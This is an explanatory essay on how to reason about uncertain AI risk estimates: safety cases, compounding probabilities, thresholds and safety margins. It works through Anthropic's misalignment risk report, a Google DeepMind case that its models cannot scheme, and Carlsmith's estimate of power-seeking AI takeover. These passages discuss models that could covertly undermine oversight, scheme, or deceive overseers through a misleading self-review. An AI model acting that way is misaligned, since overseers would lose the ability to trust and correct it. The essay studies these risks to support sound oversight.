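AI modellers may also be able to learn from their mistakes sooner than climate economists. Checking a damage function could take a century, but a forecast that AI will double the number of ransomware attacks could fail within a year. Murray and colleagues expect one of their risk models to be testable in this way, because it predicts an increase in attacks large enough for security companies to notice. However, attackers would be using several AI models by then, most of them probably newer than the one in the forecast, so it would be difficult to tell which had caused the increase. Modellers may also have no outcomes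 to learn from until it is too late to prevent the catastrophes that concern developers most.

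## Safety arguments built from many uncertain claims

When a harm has never happened and nobody can confidently calculate its risk, a developer may instead rely on a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and AI developers have begun to do the same. The steps in a safety case are claims instead of quantities, and doubt can grow or shrink from one step to the next, depending on how the argument combines the claims.

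### Required claims and backups

Suppose a conclusion depends on seven claims, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all seven hold is 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be 99.3 percent sure of every claim.

If nobody knows how the claims are linked, the developer can still put limits on the answer:

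1 − sum of the doubts ≤ P(all claims hold) ≤ probability of the least certain claim

If a safety argument needs seven claims to be true, and each has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 35 percent. The argument therefore has between a 65 and 95 percent chance of working. The chance that the system is safe may be higher, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the collider analysis did.

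In other arguments, it is enough for any one claim to be true. The fraud developer might argue that its model isn't good enough to help criminals, that the model would refuse to help them, and that banks would stop the payments anyway. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The table shows how much the arrangement matters for seven claims.

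| Probability of each claim | All seven required, independent | All seven required, links unknown | Any one enough, independent | Any one enough, links unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0–50% | 99.2% | 50–100% |
| 80% | 21% | 0–80% | 99.999% | 80–100% |
| 95% | 70% | 65–95% | over 99.9999% | 95–100% |

Without arithmetic, people misjudge both the chance that several events will all happen and the chance that at least one will. In an experiment the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48 percent chance of winning and the single draw had a 50 percent chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble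 in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which had a 52 percent chance of winning.

Claims that share a common cause tend to be true or false together. This makes the conclusion more likely, up to the 95 percent limit, when the argument requires every claim, but it removes most of the protection when the claims are backups for one another. In the fraud developer's argument, the chance that all three backups fail could be as high as 20 percent, 25 times what it would be if the claims were independent.

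A reviewer therefore has to find out which claims are required and which are backups before multiplying any probabilities. A simple test is to imagine that one claim is false and everything else is true, and ask whether the conclusion still follows. The fourth claim in the fraud developer's argument is that its list of possible frauds is complete. If the other three claims concern only the frauds on the list, they cannot make up for an omission from it. If the fourth claim has a 90 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 × 0.992, or 89.3 percent. Raising one backup from 80 to 90 percent would increase that only to 89.6 percent, while raising the required claim to 95 percent would increase it to 94.2 percent.

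### Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment

Most real arguments mix the two arrangements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long argument about misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings is low. The argument rests on eight claims:

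1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, is very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low.
5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated.
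6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated.
7. Threat modelling is sufficient.
8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Anthropic combines uncertain claims by dividing the expected harm into sources and adding up the harm from each. For each source, it multiplies the chance of misalignment, the harm that would follow, and the chance that nobody would stop it.

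| Source of harm | Why it should be small to begin with | Why it should be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Claim 2 | Claim 5 |
| Unknown and pervasive | Claim 3 | Claim 6 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
| Routes to harm that Anthropic did not list | Claim 7 | – |
| Deliberately engineered | Claim 8 | – |

The risk from a source is low if either factor in its row is low enough, so one claim can be sufficient even if the other fails. The total risk is low only if every row's risk is low, because one large source would make the total large.

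As an invented example, suppose that known and context-dependent misalignment each have a 2 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and a 10 percent chance of going unstopped. For pervasive misalignment, suppose the figures are 3 and 30 percent. The three sources then contribute 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points to a total risk of 1.3 percent. Pervasive misalignment accounts for about 70 percent of the total, even though Anthropic calls it "very unlikely", because the backup safeguards against it are the weakest.

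Claim 1 is missing from the table because it supports several of the others. Anthropic treats not having observed severe misalignment as evidence that there is little of it, and this reasoning works only if the models could not have hidden it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is false, and that every probability in the example triples if it is. The three sources would add up to 11.7 percent if Claim 1 were false, instead of 1.3 percent, and the weighted average of the two cases would be 2.3 percent. Half of that average would come from the case in which Claim 1 is false, which a reviewer who checked each row separately would miss.

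If Claim 7 is false, no other claim compensates for it, although safeguards against the eight listed pathways to harm might also stop some that nobody thought of. An unlisted pathway with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would add nearly as much risk as the three covered sources combined.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 differently, with four reasons to doubt that its models have unknown pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models (which makes it "unlikely"), experiments with deliberately harmful training ("somewhat unlikely"), the way it trained these particular models ("somewhat unlikely"), and its assessment of their behaviour ("unlikely"). From these it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four individual ratings.

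That can be legitimate, because separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion reinforce each other. Suppose that someone starts from even odds, and that each reason alone would lower the probability to 20 percent for "unlikely" or 35 percent for "somewhat unlikely". If the reasons are independent, the odds multiply:

(20 ÷ 80) × (35 ÷ 65) × (35 ÷ 65) × (20 ÷ 80) = 0.018

The resulting probability is about 1.8 percent. If the four reasons all reflect the same observations, the probability stays at 20 percent. The true probability is somewhere between these figures, because the experience with earlier models is informative only if Claim 1 was also true of them. It would be a mistake to multiply the four probabilities, which would give 0.5 percent, because the reasons are evidence about one possibility, not four barriers that a harm must pass.

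For the largest group of threats, Anthropic supports Claim 5 with a chain of four further claims, each of which assumes the one before. If each claim has a 90 percent chance of being true when the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent.

Researchers had usually pictured a safety case that might rest on any one of three pillars: the model is incapable of the harm, it is well aligned, or outside controls would stop it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reported that Anthropic's first report of this kind, a 2025 pilot, had found this approach inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The pilot took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. For each of nine pathways to harm, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance each source provided.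 This makes the argument longer, but it lets readers see which pathways depend on a single source.

METR, the outside evaluator, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the claims supported the conclusion, but they had no separate access to the evidence for the claims. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier model, assessed the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis.

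A reviewer can also accept a conclusion but reject a step in the argument for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment. This can catch ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor backup for Claim 1, because a model able and inclined to deceive its overseers could give a misleading review.

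### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

The calculations above needed invented numbers because the claims are stated in words. Words for likelihood mean very different things to different people. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

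Defining probability terms in advance does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a probability of up to 33 percent, "very unlikely" as up to 10 percent, and "likely" as at least 66 percent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked volunteers to assign numerical probabilities to these kinds of terms in sentences from IPCC reports. The answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even among volunteers who had the definitions in front of them. Including the numerical range in the sentence itself brought the answers closer to the intended meaning.

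Differences in how readers interpret verbal probabilities also compound. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 2 percent and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in Claim 6 to mean 70 percent. For that reader, the risk from pervasive misalignment is 2 percent × 30 percent, or 0.6 percent. Another reader takes the phrases to mean 10 percent and 55 percent, which gives 4.5 percent. Both readings are reasonable, but the second risk is more than seven times the first. If both readers agreed with every sentence, neither would notice the disagreement.

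"Low" is even harder to convert, because in Claims 2 and 4 it describes expected harm, which combines a probability with an amount of damage. A 10 percent chance of a minor incident has the same expected harm as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster a thousand times worse, but a board might respond to the two very differently. Words are still reasonable when assessors have no basis for a figure as precise as "1.8 percent". A range beside each word, such as "unlikely (5 to 25 percent)", would avoid false precision and let readers do the multiplication.

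### How assurance specialists treat confidence

Safety engineers have tried for decades to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined the proposed methods and showed that they could give implausible results. Supporters of the methods had usually given an example with a sensible-looking answer, but had seldom compared the answers with what later happened to real systems. A calculated confidence of 97 percent may therefore depend more on the method used than on the system being assessed.

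Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts more weight on the logic. In each step of a safety case, the lower claims must guarantee the higher one if they are true. Any assumption needed to close a gap becomes a separate claim that someone must defend. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. The remaining doubts can then be added up, as in the formula for required claims, without assuming that they are independent.

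In 2026 outside reviewers, including researchers at SaferAI, applied Assurance 2.0 to a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of their own. The company reasoned that a model would need to be good both at acting undetected and at understanding its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. On that reasoning, the two inabilities are backups for each other, because a model that lacks either skill cannot succeed.

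The reviewers found new problems that materially affected the scope of the safety case and its usefulness for decisions. Scope is easy to overlook when calculating confidence. If a developer proves that a model is safe in one setting and an executive releases it in another, the argument also needs the claim that the two settings are alike. The executive may treat that claim as certain because nobody wrote it down. The reviewers had only limited contact with Google DeepMind and recommended that developers give outsiders more of the information needed to check such arguments.

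A safety case can also fail because the people writing it already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and treated the work as paperwork. That assumption weakened every claim at once, so no calculation that treated the claims as independent would have detected the problem.

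OpenAI's new guidelines include a safeguard against this. In September 2026 the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report by 卜, describes the review process. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a later discovery,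 such as a new security flaw, could invalidate the argument, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

Because each reviewer can veto a run, a fatal flaw gets through only if all of them miss it. If three reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of missing the flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But if each would wrongly veto 10 percent of sound runs, together they would stop 27 percent of them. The reviewers also all read the same document and work for the same company, so their mistakes are probably linked. The written dissent may help more than a third veto, because it gives them something to read that did not come from the people who want to go ahead.

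### When multiplication makes a risk look too small

A safety argument becomes weaker as it requires more uncertain claims, because the probability that all of them are true falls. The same calculation makes a disaster look improbable when many claims must be true for it to happen, and an assessor can unintentionally exaggerate this effect.

The best-known example in AI is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

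| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems that can plan and understand their situation become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
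| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the individual steps multiply to about 5 percent. He later raised the total to about 10 percent without publishing new figures for the steps. Moderate increases in the first five probabilities, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, would be enough to produce that change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the danger in such estimates the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Assuming about a 50 percent chance at each stage, Silver put Trump's overall chance at roughly 2 percent, but Trump went on to win the nomination.

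Part of the objection is that people do not fully account for the earlier steps when they estimate the later ones. A candidate who has passed five stages is evidently stronger than expected and will probably pass the sixth. If the candidate has a 50 percent chance of passing the first stage and a 90 percent chance of passing each later one after passing those before it, the chance of passing all six is about 30 percent, compared with about 2 percent if every stage is given a 50 percent chance.

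Using many steps can also distort the result, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If an assessor assigns 90 percent to each of ten steps when the right figure is 99 percent, the combined probability comes out at 35 percent instead of 90. The assessor may also overlook other routes to the same outcome, which has the same effect as setting a leak term to zero.

Carlsmith's estimate is partly protected against this objection. He asked for conditional probabilities explicitly, and none of his first five figures is above 80 percent, so they are not near-certainties that he was reluctant to call certain. The estimate is more vulnerable to the criticism that it omits other routes to catastrophe, since it counts only catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, argued in 2022 that the structure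 should be reversed, because many things must go right for humanity to survive advanced AI and any one failure could be fatal. Someone who lists six conditions for survival and multiplies their probabilities will get a low chance of survival, for the same reasons that Carlsmith got a low chance of catastrophe. If the same person does both calculations and the results do not add up to 100 percent, at least one of them is wrong.

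Defenders of such estimates can reply that the fallacy lies in the inputs, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer however many there are. The marble experiment also shows that people tend to overestimate the probability of a chain when they judge it as a whole, so refusing to multiply has its own bias. Two sensible checks are to estimate the total directly as well, as with SaferAI's narrow and broad questions, and to merge some of the steps and see whether the answer changes.

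The same caution applies to safety cases. Anthropic supports Claim 4 partly by arguing that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. A long list of such steps could make the model look safer than it is. A hostile reviewer could also divide a sound safety argument into 20 claims, assign each a 95 percent probability, and multiply them to conclude that the argument has a 36 percent chance of being right.

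### "Dissolving" the risk

In 2022, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* replaced the point estimates in Carlsmith's six steps with probability distributions. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund whose central estimate was a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if advanced AI was invented. Its method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when the galaxy seems to have room for many.

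The essay surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but assumed that advanced AI would be invented, set no deadline, and separated out-of-control AI from AI that people had deliberately told to cause harm. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe. The essay then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers.

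In about half of the simulations the risk was below 3 percent, and in about 5 percent of them it was 50 percent or more. The results are lopsided because one low answer makes the whole product small, and multiplying by a high answer cannot raise it again. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give about 1 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent would leave that unchanged. The essay reported a headline figure of 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the simulated risks, and concluded that the AI risk community had been overestimating the danger.

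The simulation does not support that conclusion. Because the draws are independent, the average simulated risk should still be close to 18.7 percent. The essay's figure is about a tenth as large because it switched to a different kind of average. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 30 percent. The probability of the disaster is the ordinary average, 15.5 percent. An insurer who based premiums on the geometric mean, 5.5 percent, should expect to lose money.

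The Fermi paradox is different from Carlsmith's estimate because it involves a count, and an average count is a bad guide to the chance of seeing nobody. If a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50 percent chance of an empty sky. Carlsmith's product doesn't have this problem because it is already a probability. If a coin toss decided whether catastrophe was certain or impossible, the average of those two probabilities would be 50 percent, which is the correct probability of catastrophe.

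The essay acknowledges another objection, from a critic of the original method, that every extra step is another chance to draw a low number, so the result depends on how many steps the modeller divides the route into. In the essay's test, merging the six steps into four made very low risks somewhat less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. Using only the self-described experts' answers reduced the share of simulations with a risk below 3 percent to 35–40 percent.

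Drawing the answers independently is a more serious weakness. The essay concedes that its method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated, and people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next. Suppose one person gives every step 90 percent and another gives every step 40 percent. Their totals are 53 percent and 0.4 percent, which average 27 percent. Mixing their answers step by step, which SaferAI avoids, gives an average of only 7.5 percent.

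The survey offers weak evidence of the same effect. When the 42 people estimated the chance of catastrophe directly, their average was 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the steps. For the experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. We would expect a gap in this direction if Yudkowsky's objection is right, but we would also expect one because the calculation multiplied averages taken across people who disagreed. Multiplying each person's own six answers before averaging would separate the two explanations.

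The essay makes a stronger argument about what the spread means for planning. If half of the plausible cases have a risk below 3 percent and a few have one above 50 percent, a policy designed for a risk of 18.7 percent may suit none of them. The experts and the other respondents answered most questions similarly. They differed most on whether misaligned AI that had gained some power would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put the probability at 76 percent, and the whole group put it at 57 percent.

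## Comparing an uncertain estimate with a threshold

The fraud developer set its annual limit of $40 million before it knew how uncertain its estimate would be. Its simulation has since produced several figures the developer could compare with the limit, and the model passes on some and fails on others.

### Naming the statistic

| Rule | Figure for the fraud model | Result | Highest median loss that would pass |
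|---|---|---|---|
| The median must be below $40 million | $20 million | Pass | $40 million |
| The chance of exceeding $40 million must be below 35 percent | 30 percent | Pass | $24 million |
| The mean must be below $40 million | $49 million | Fail | $16 million |
| The chance of exceeding $40 million must be below 10 percent | 30 percent | Fail | $7.2 million |
| The 95th percentile must be below $40 million | $180 million | Fail | $4.4 million |

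The last column assumes that the spread stays at a factor of 9 in each direction. "Keep annual losses below $40 million" could mean any of these five rules. The strictest allows a median loss one-ninth as large as the most lenient does. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to specify which statistic it applies to. Otherwise, people who want to release the model can choose a statistic after seeing the results.

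A limit on a percentile is also a limit on a probability, because the 95th percentile is below $40 million only when the chance of exceeding $40 million is below 5 percent. Whether a model passes does not depend on how large the losses beyond the limit are. Two models with a 4 percent chance of exceeding $40 million would both pass, even if the worst case were about $50 million for one and $50 billion for the other. A limit on the mean would stop the second model, but it would allow a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $30 billion loss, which averages only $30 million a year.

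A developer that worries about both ordinary losses and disasters can set two limits. It might accept at most a 10 percent chance of losses above $40 million and at most a 0.1 percent chance of losses above $1 billion. The fraud model exceeds both limits. Its chance of causing losses above $1 billion is about 0.2 percent even if the errors in the four factors are independent.

Developers should also state in the threshold what they are comparing the loss with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with an appropriate base case. If the same criminals would have stolen an average of $30 million without the model, the model adds $19 million to the mean loss and meets a $40 million limit on the increase.

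### What each mistake costs

To choose a tolerance, a developer can compare the costs of two possible mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and *M* the cost of missing a crossing, after subtracting what the safeguards would have cost. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold,

expected cost of adding safeguards needlessly = (1 − *p*) × *C*

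expected cost of leaving out necessary safeguards = *p* × *M*

Adding safeguards is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which happens when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*)

If *M* is 19 times *C*, the developer should act when the chance of a crossing is above 5 percent. The model that solved 16 of 40 hacking tasks had about a 10 percent chance of being over its threshold, so its developer should add the safeguards. With *C* at $1 million and *M* at $19 million, the expected cost of a mistake is $0.9 million if the developer adds the safeguards and $1.9 million if it doesn't.

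A developer that reports "not reached" and takes no action whenever the score is below the threshold is in effect acting only when a crossing is more likely than not. This rule is right only if acting unnecessarily is as harmful as failing to act when the threshold has been crossed.

The developer does not need a precise value for *M*. If *M* is between 10 and 100 times *C*, the threshold for acting is between 1 and 9 percent, so a 10 percent chance is enough anywhere in that range. But *M* depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the harm in the example above, *M* would fall from 19 to 9 times *C*. The threshold would then rise to 10 percent, which would make the 16-of-40 result borderline.

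The answer also depends on who bears the consequences of each error. Needless safeguards mostly burden the developer, while a missed crossing mostly harms other people. If the developer counted only a tenth of *M*, it would wait to add safeguards until the chance of a crossing reached 34 percent. Competition can also raise *C*. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could become less safe. These are reasons for someone other than the developer to set the ratio of *M* to *C*, or at least to review it.

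For a catastrophe, *M* may be so large that hardly any test could clear the model. If *M* is 999 times *C*, the developer should act when the probability that the model has the dangerous ability is above 0.1 percent. A long test might reduce sampling error enough to meet that threshold, but the evaluators would also have to be 99.9 percent sure that weak elicitation had not hidden the ability.

Developers have sometimes acted without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions fit the cost rule, but neither company named a probability at which it would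 act, so outsiders can't predict the next decision from these cases.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the level a developer wants to stay below and the level at which it acts. Raman and colleagues recommend margins wide enough to cover uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards.

Evaluators can use the cost rule to set a margin before they run a test. With 40 hacking tasks and a uniform prior, a score of 15 leaves about a 6 percent chance that the true success rate is at least 50 percent, and a score of 14 leaves about 3 percent. A developer that acts when this chance exceeds 5 percent should therefore add safeguards at 15 successes instead of 20.

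The margin greatly reduces the chance of missing a model that is exactly at the threshold, but it also catches many models that are below it:

| Developer adds safeguards at | Chance of needless safeguards if the true rate is 40 percent | Chance of missing the crossing if the true rate is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 tasks | 13% | 44% |
| 15 of 40 tasks | 68% | 4% |
| 70 of 160 tasks | 19% | 5% |

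The last row shows the effect of a longer test. With 160 tasks, the same 5 percent rule gives a margin of about 6 percentage points instead of 12.5, and the developer needlessly restricts far fewer models. A developer that finds its safety margin too restrictive can often narrow it by measuring more precisely.

A developer needs a margin for progress between assessments, and larger tests do not reduce it. If time horizons grow 2.6-fold in six months, a developer that tests every six months and must act before the horizon reaches 16 hours should act once it reaches about 6 hours, even if its measurements are perfect.

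The people who compare the estimate with the threshold are best placed to add the margin, because they can see the whole range. If the evaluators have already reported a cautious score and the threat modellers have used a cautious estimate of the loss, adding another margin at the threshold would repeat the compounding that made the EPA's Superfund estimates so high.

### Limits on ability and limits on risk

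At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The agreement let companies define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or in other ways, and most chose capabilities. Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' cyber thresholds and found that many relied solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had little connection to empirical evidence.

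The wording of thresholds often leaves room for judgment. Microsoft's "high" level refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill. Magic, a developer of coding models, used one number that testers could try to measure, a tenfold fall in the cost of finding previously unknown software flaws. But it also referred to a "substantial chance" that a talented undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. Meta based what it called risk thresholds on outcomes, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, but its fraud threshold gives neither a probability nor an amount of money.

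A capability threshold doesn't account for factors outside the model, such as how many people misuse it. Suppose the developer in the fraud example required stronger safeguards once a criminal's chance of success reached 3 percent. At 2 percent, the model would pass whether 100 or 1,000 criminals used it, although the median loss would be $20 million with 100 criminals and $200 million with 1,000. A new safeguard that halved the number of attempts would not change the result either.

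A risk threshold covers all of this and lets officials compare fraud with other dangers. According to Raman and colleagues, Koessler et al. (2024) argued for defining thresholds mainly by likelihood and impact for similar reasons. But the estimate depends on every guess in the chain. Raman and colleagues warn that for rare or new catastrophes, the estimate may be a very broad range instead of a clear line. A developer that wanted to pass could lower its guess about the number of criminals, and a reviewer would find that guess much harder to check than a test score.

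Developers can combine the two by working backwards from an acceptable risk to an ability they can test. If the fraud developer applies its $40 million limit to the mean, the mean chance of success can be at most 2 percent, because the means of the other three factors multiply to $1.95 billion. The median can then be at most 1.6 percent. The experts' curve rises from 1 percent at the third benchmark task to 3 percent at the fourth, so it reaches 1.6 percent about a third of the way between them. That point is the capability threshold, and a model halfway between the two tasks would exceed it.

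This gives the evaluators a fixed target and shows readers where it came from. The target must be updated when the other factors change. If the expected number of criminals doubled, the highest acceptable median chance of success would fall to 0.8 percent, and an unchanged model that had passed the year before might fail.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold in its policy at the time for AI that speeds up AI research. Fast progress in this area could make all the other dangers develop more quickly. Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after the determination.

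Under the July version, Anthropic can meet the new threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as it would be without significant AI help, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

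Anthropic reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by a security commentator, links the lower confidence to saturated tests. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible".

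METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. A reader told only that the figure is "less than 2" would probably imagine something lower. In November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although the catastrophic risk was low. The threshold is a limit on the pace of research, so Anthropic could cross it well before a catastrophe became likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July.

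METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of its team thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a figure of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the upper part of that interval is lognormal, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Under the cost rule, that chance is enough to justify acting if missing the crossing would be at least twice as bad as responding needlessly.

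The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The baseline was also uncertain, because Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The policy partly guards against this by also requiring a doubling of the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained over at least three model generations without significant AI help.

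Even an exact measurement would leave room for disagreement about the definition. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. If the pace had exactly doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, so the doubled pace would be only about 1.7 times the rate that Anthropic would have had that October without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

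On November 9, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

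Anthropic had good reason to include expectations in its rule. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show faster progress only after the research responsible is over. In the same series of filings, the company acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included the forecasts for future models, and the filing did not give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

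The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training when it meets this threshold. The company plans instead to keep central logs of all critical AI development, have AI search them for threats from staff and from AI systems, start ambitious security projects, and publish reports that outsiders review. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security against the strongest state attackers, but does not commit to adopting them on its own. These responses affect both sides of the cost rule. A needless logging system costs much less than a needless pause, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence, but the logs may also prevent less harm if the threshold has really been crossed.

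### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for hacking. The lower one, High, covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Jackson and colleagues quote two definitions of the higher one, Critical. In the first, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In the second, it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development, so deciding too late that a model is Critical could leave it under-protected inside the company.

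eWeek has reported that OpenAI's models reached the Critical level, prompting the company to overhaul its controls. The evidence for such a decision is lopsided. If a model breaks into several well-defended systems on its own, testers have direct evidence of the ability. If it fails, they may have used poor tools or stopped too early. "Many" adds another difficulty, since a model that succeeds against three of ten test systems could be on either side of the line. OpenAI's definitions do not include a probability, so "reached" could mean that the company considers the ability likely or only that it can't rule it out.

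### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires more on these points than most companies' policies do. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm, using methods that are at least state of the art. They can express an estimate in numbers or words, as a probability distribution, a score or a matrix.

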